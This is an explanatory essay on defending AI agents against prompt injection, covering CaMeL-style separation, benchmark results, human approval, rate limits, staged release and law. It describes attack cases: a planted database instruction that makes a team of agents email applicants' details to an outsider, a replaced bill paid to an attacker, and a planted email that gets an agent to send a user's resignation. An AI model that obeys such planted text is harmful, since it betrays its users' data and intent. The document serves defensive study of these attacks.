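
The second row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents the rival defense. None of the 629 attacks in its test succeeded against CaMeL, so by the rule of three, the success rate for independent attacks of the same kind is probably below 0.5 percent. But the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it and were comparing it with their own system, so CaMeL's design may not explain all of the fall from 77 to 30 percent.

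In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking test with CaMeL's rules on and off to separate the effect of the rules from that of its two models. They sorted 144 pairs of task and attack by whether the plan for the task could also serve the attack. In 97 pairs it could not, so separating the two models should generally be enough to stop the attack. With the rules off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the rules on, none did, but the number of ordinary tasks CaMeL completed fell by nearly half, to an average of 6 out of 16. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were so few tasks. The rules might help more against attackers who know CaMeL's design, since the benchmark's attacks did not target it.

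The open-ended tasks in the last row come from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). In these tasks, an agent learns some of the necessary steps only along the way, for example when a checkout page requires it to log in first. CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any page, so it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, which helps explain why CaMeL looked practical at first. Their own benchmark is extreme in the other direction, because every task requires a change of plan. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out one way a person could have helped.

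A better planner reduces the loss in completed tasks but doesn't eliminate it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks with CaMeL's policy rules off. Separation lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Stronger models are better at writing a complete plan in advance, but they still can't plan for steps that appear only in text they aren't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of the design.

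One response is to build agents for narrower jobs. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper in which eleven researchers recommend designs that prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Such designs suit a company that wants an agent to process invoices, but not a person who wants a general assistant.

### Attacks that get around the separation

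Some tasks require the agent to follow text that an attacker controls. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced the bill, the assistant does what the user asked by paying the attacker. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose plan can permit particular untrusted data to be used in a sensitive action. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both successful attacks involved a replaced payment request. Removing the permission blocked that attack but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models tested.

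Agents that are each protected can still be unsafe when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent read the details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A second agent, which coordinated the team, had its quarantined model summarize the details, then put the summary in a message to the third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

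The repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and the interpreter enforces the separation. In a test of 949 attacks on each of five models, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9 percent with no separation, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and zero with the repair. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even with no separation, so the attacks were too weak to show how much the design adds for that model.

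Mistakes in the interpreter can also undo the protection. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a value as secret only if the program changes it. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the mark, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak. The proof covers how information flows through the program, but not whether a bill is real.

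### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection completely

Developers and security agencies have become fairly open about the limits of defenses against such attacks. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trains another model to attack the agent, then retrains the agent on the attacks that work.

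David C reached a similar conclusion by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection reliably because a database can handle commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, so it can't separate the two in the same way. David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 is stricter and recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

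CaMeL doesn't contradict these statements, because its guarantee concerns the software around the model. Its designers don't consider prompt injection solved either. They list remaining problems that include writing and maintaining the rules and the burden on users of approving exceptions.

### Asking a person first

That burden matters because most systems rely on a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. In one attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a planted email instructed the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. A confirmation screen showing the recipient and the full text would have given the user a good chance to stop it. A summary written by the same model might not have helped, because the model was already following the planted instruction.

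People who approve requests all day stop reading them. Willison thinks even careful people are at risk, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The user will approve legitimate requests for about 100 days before seeing a malicious one. If the assistant asks only about unfamiliar recipients, twice a day, the same attack is one request in 200, and the user has far more reason to read each one.

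If a system asks for approval only before dangerous actions, someone must decide which actions are dangerous. The agencies recommend that designers or operators decide, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction might conclude that it doesn't need approval. They suggest requiring approval for actions such as deleting important records, resetting systems and sending data out of a network.

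### Rate limits and backup checks

A rate limit caps the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices it. If an agent can pay out at most $200 a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for 30 days can take at most $6,000. The limit doesn't help when a single action is enough to cause the harm, as with the resignation letter.

Limits on attempts also make it slower and more expensive for an attacker to adjust an attack until it works. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because the attacker will probably cause some while making these adjustments. Neither measure helps if the attacker practices on a private copy of the product.

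Developers often add a second check in case the first one fails. How much it helps depends on whether the two fail on the same inputs. If each check misses 1 attack in 100 and their mistakes are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same attacks fool both, 1 in 100 still does. In one example, each of four filters caught at least 28 percent of the altered advertising pictures that Yuan and colleagues collected. If the filters' mistakes had been independent, at most about 27 percent of the pictures would have got past all four, but 36 percent did.

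A good backup therefore uses different information from the system it protects. A second language model that reads the same email may be misled by the same sentence, but a payment limit in the bank's software doesn't depend on the email. Backups also have to be working. In Uber's test car, the backup braking system was switched off and the operator was distracted.

### Releasing in stages and stopping safely

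Developers can limit the harm from a new version by giving it to a few users first. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day and a new version fails badly on one in 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 failures on the first day. A release to 1 percent of users would cause about one a day, with a 99.9 percent chance of at least one within a week. If somebody recognized the failure, the developers could then return to the earlier version.

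The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's permissions in stages and reducing them after failures. A small release reveals less about attackers, who may not bother with a product until it has many users. It also gives little warning of very rare failures. In the same example, a failure that occurs once in ten million requests would take 1,000 days on average to appear among 1 percent of users.

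A system also needs something safe to do when it can't continue. The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. An email assistant can save a draft without sending it, and a driverless car can pull over or stop. An attacker can trigger these responses deliberately. In 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis, which made the cars stop where they were.

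A fallback such as pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The fallback was meant for situations the car couldn't handle, but the car still had to identify what had happened to choose the right fallback.

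### What the law requires after release

Some laws require companies to keep looking for failures after a product is on sale. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyze performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for the most severe ones. The Act also requires that a person be able to bring such a system to a safe stop, and that the people overseeing it be made aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much.

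These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Under those dates, most high-risk systems on sale in late 2026 don't yet have to meet the duties. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

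Under American law, a company may need new approval before it changes a medical device. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit legal authority to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In its guidance, the agency asks companies to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the risks. For example, a company could get advance approval to retrain a program that reads scans on images from new scanners, provided the retrained program passes specified tests. These plans are in use but were still optional in late 2026. They speed up only repairs that somebody foresaw, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

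Vehicle recalls can address failures that nobody predicted. Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the federal road safety regulator within five working days and repair it free of charge. The law also covers driving software, which companies can often fix remotely. A manufacturer can file a recall before it has a repair, as Waymo did for a problem involving closed freeway lanes.
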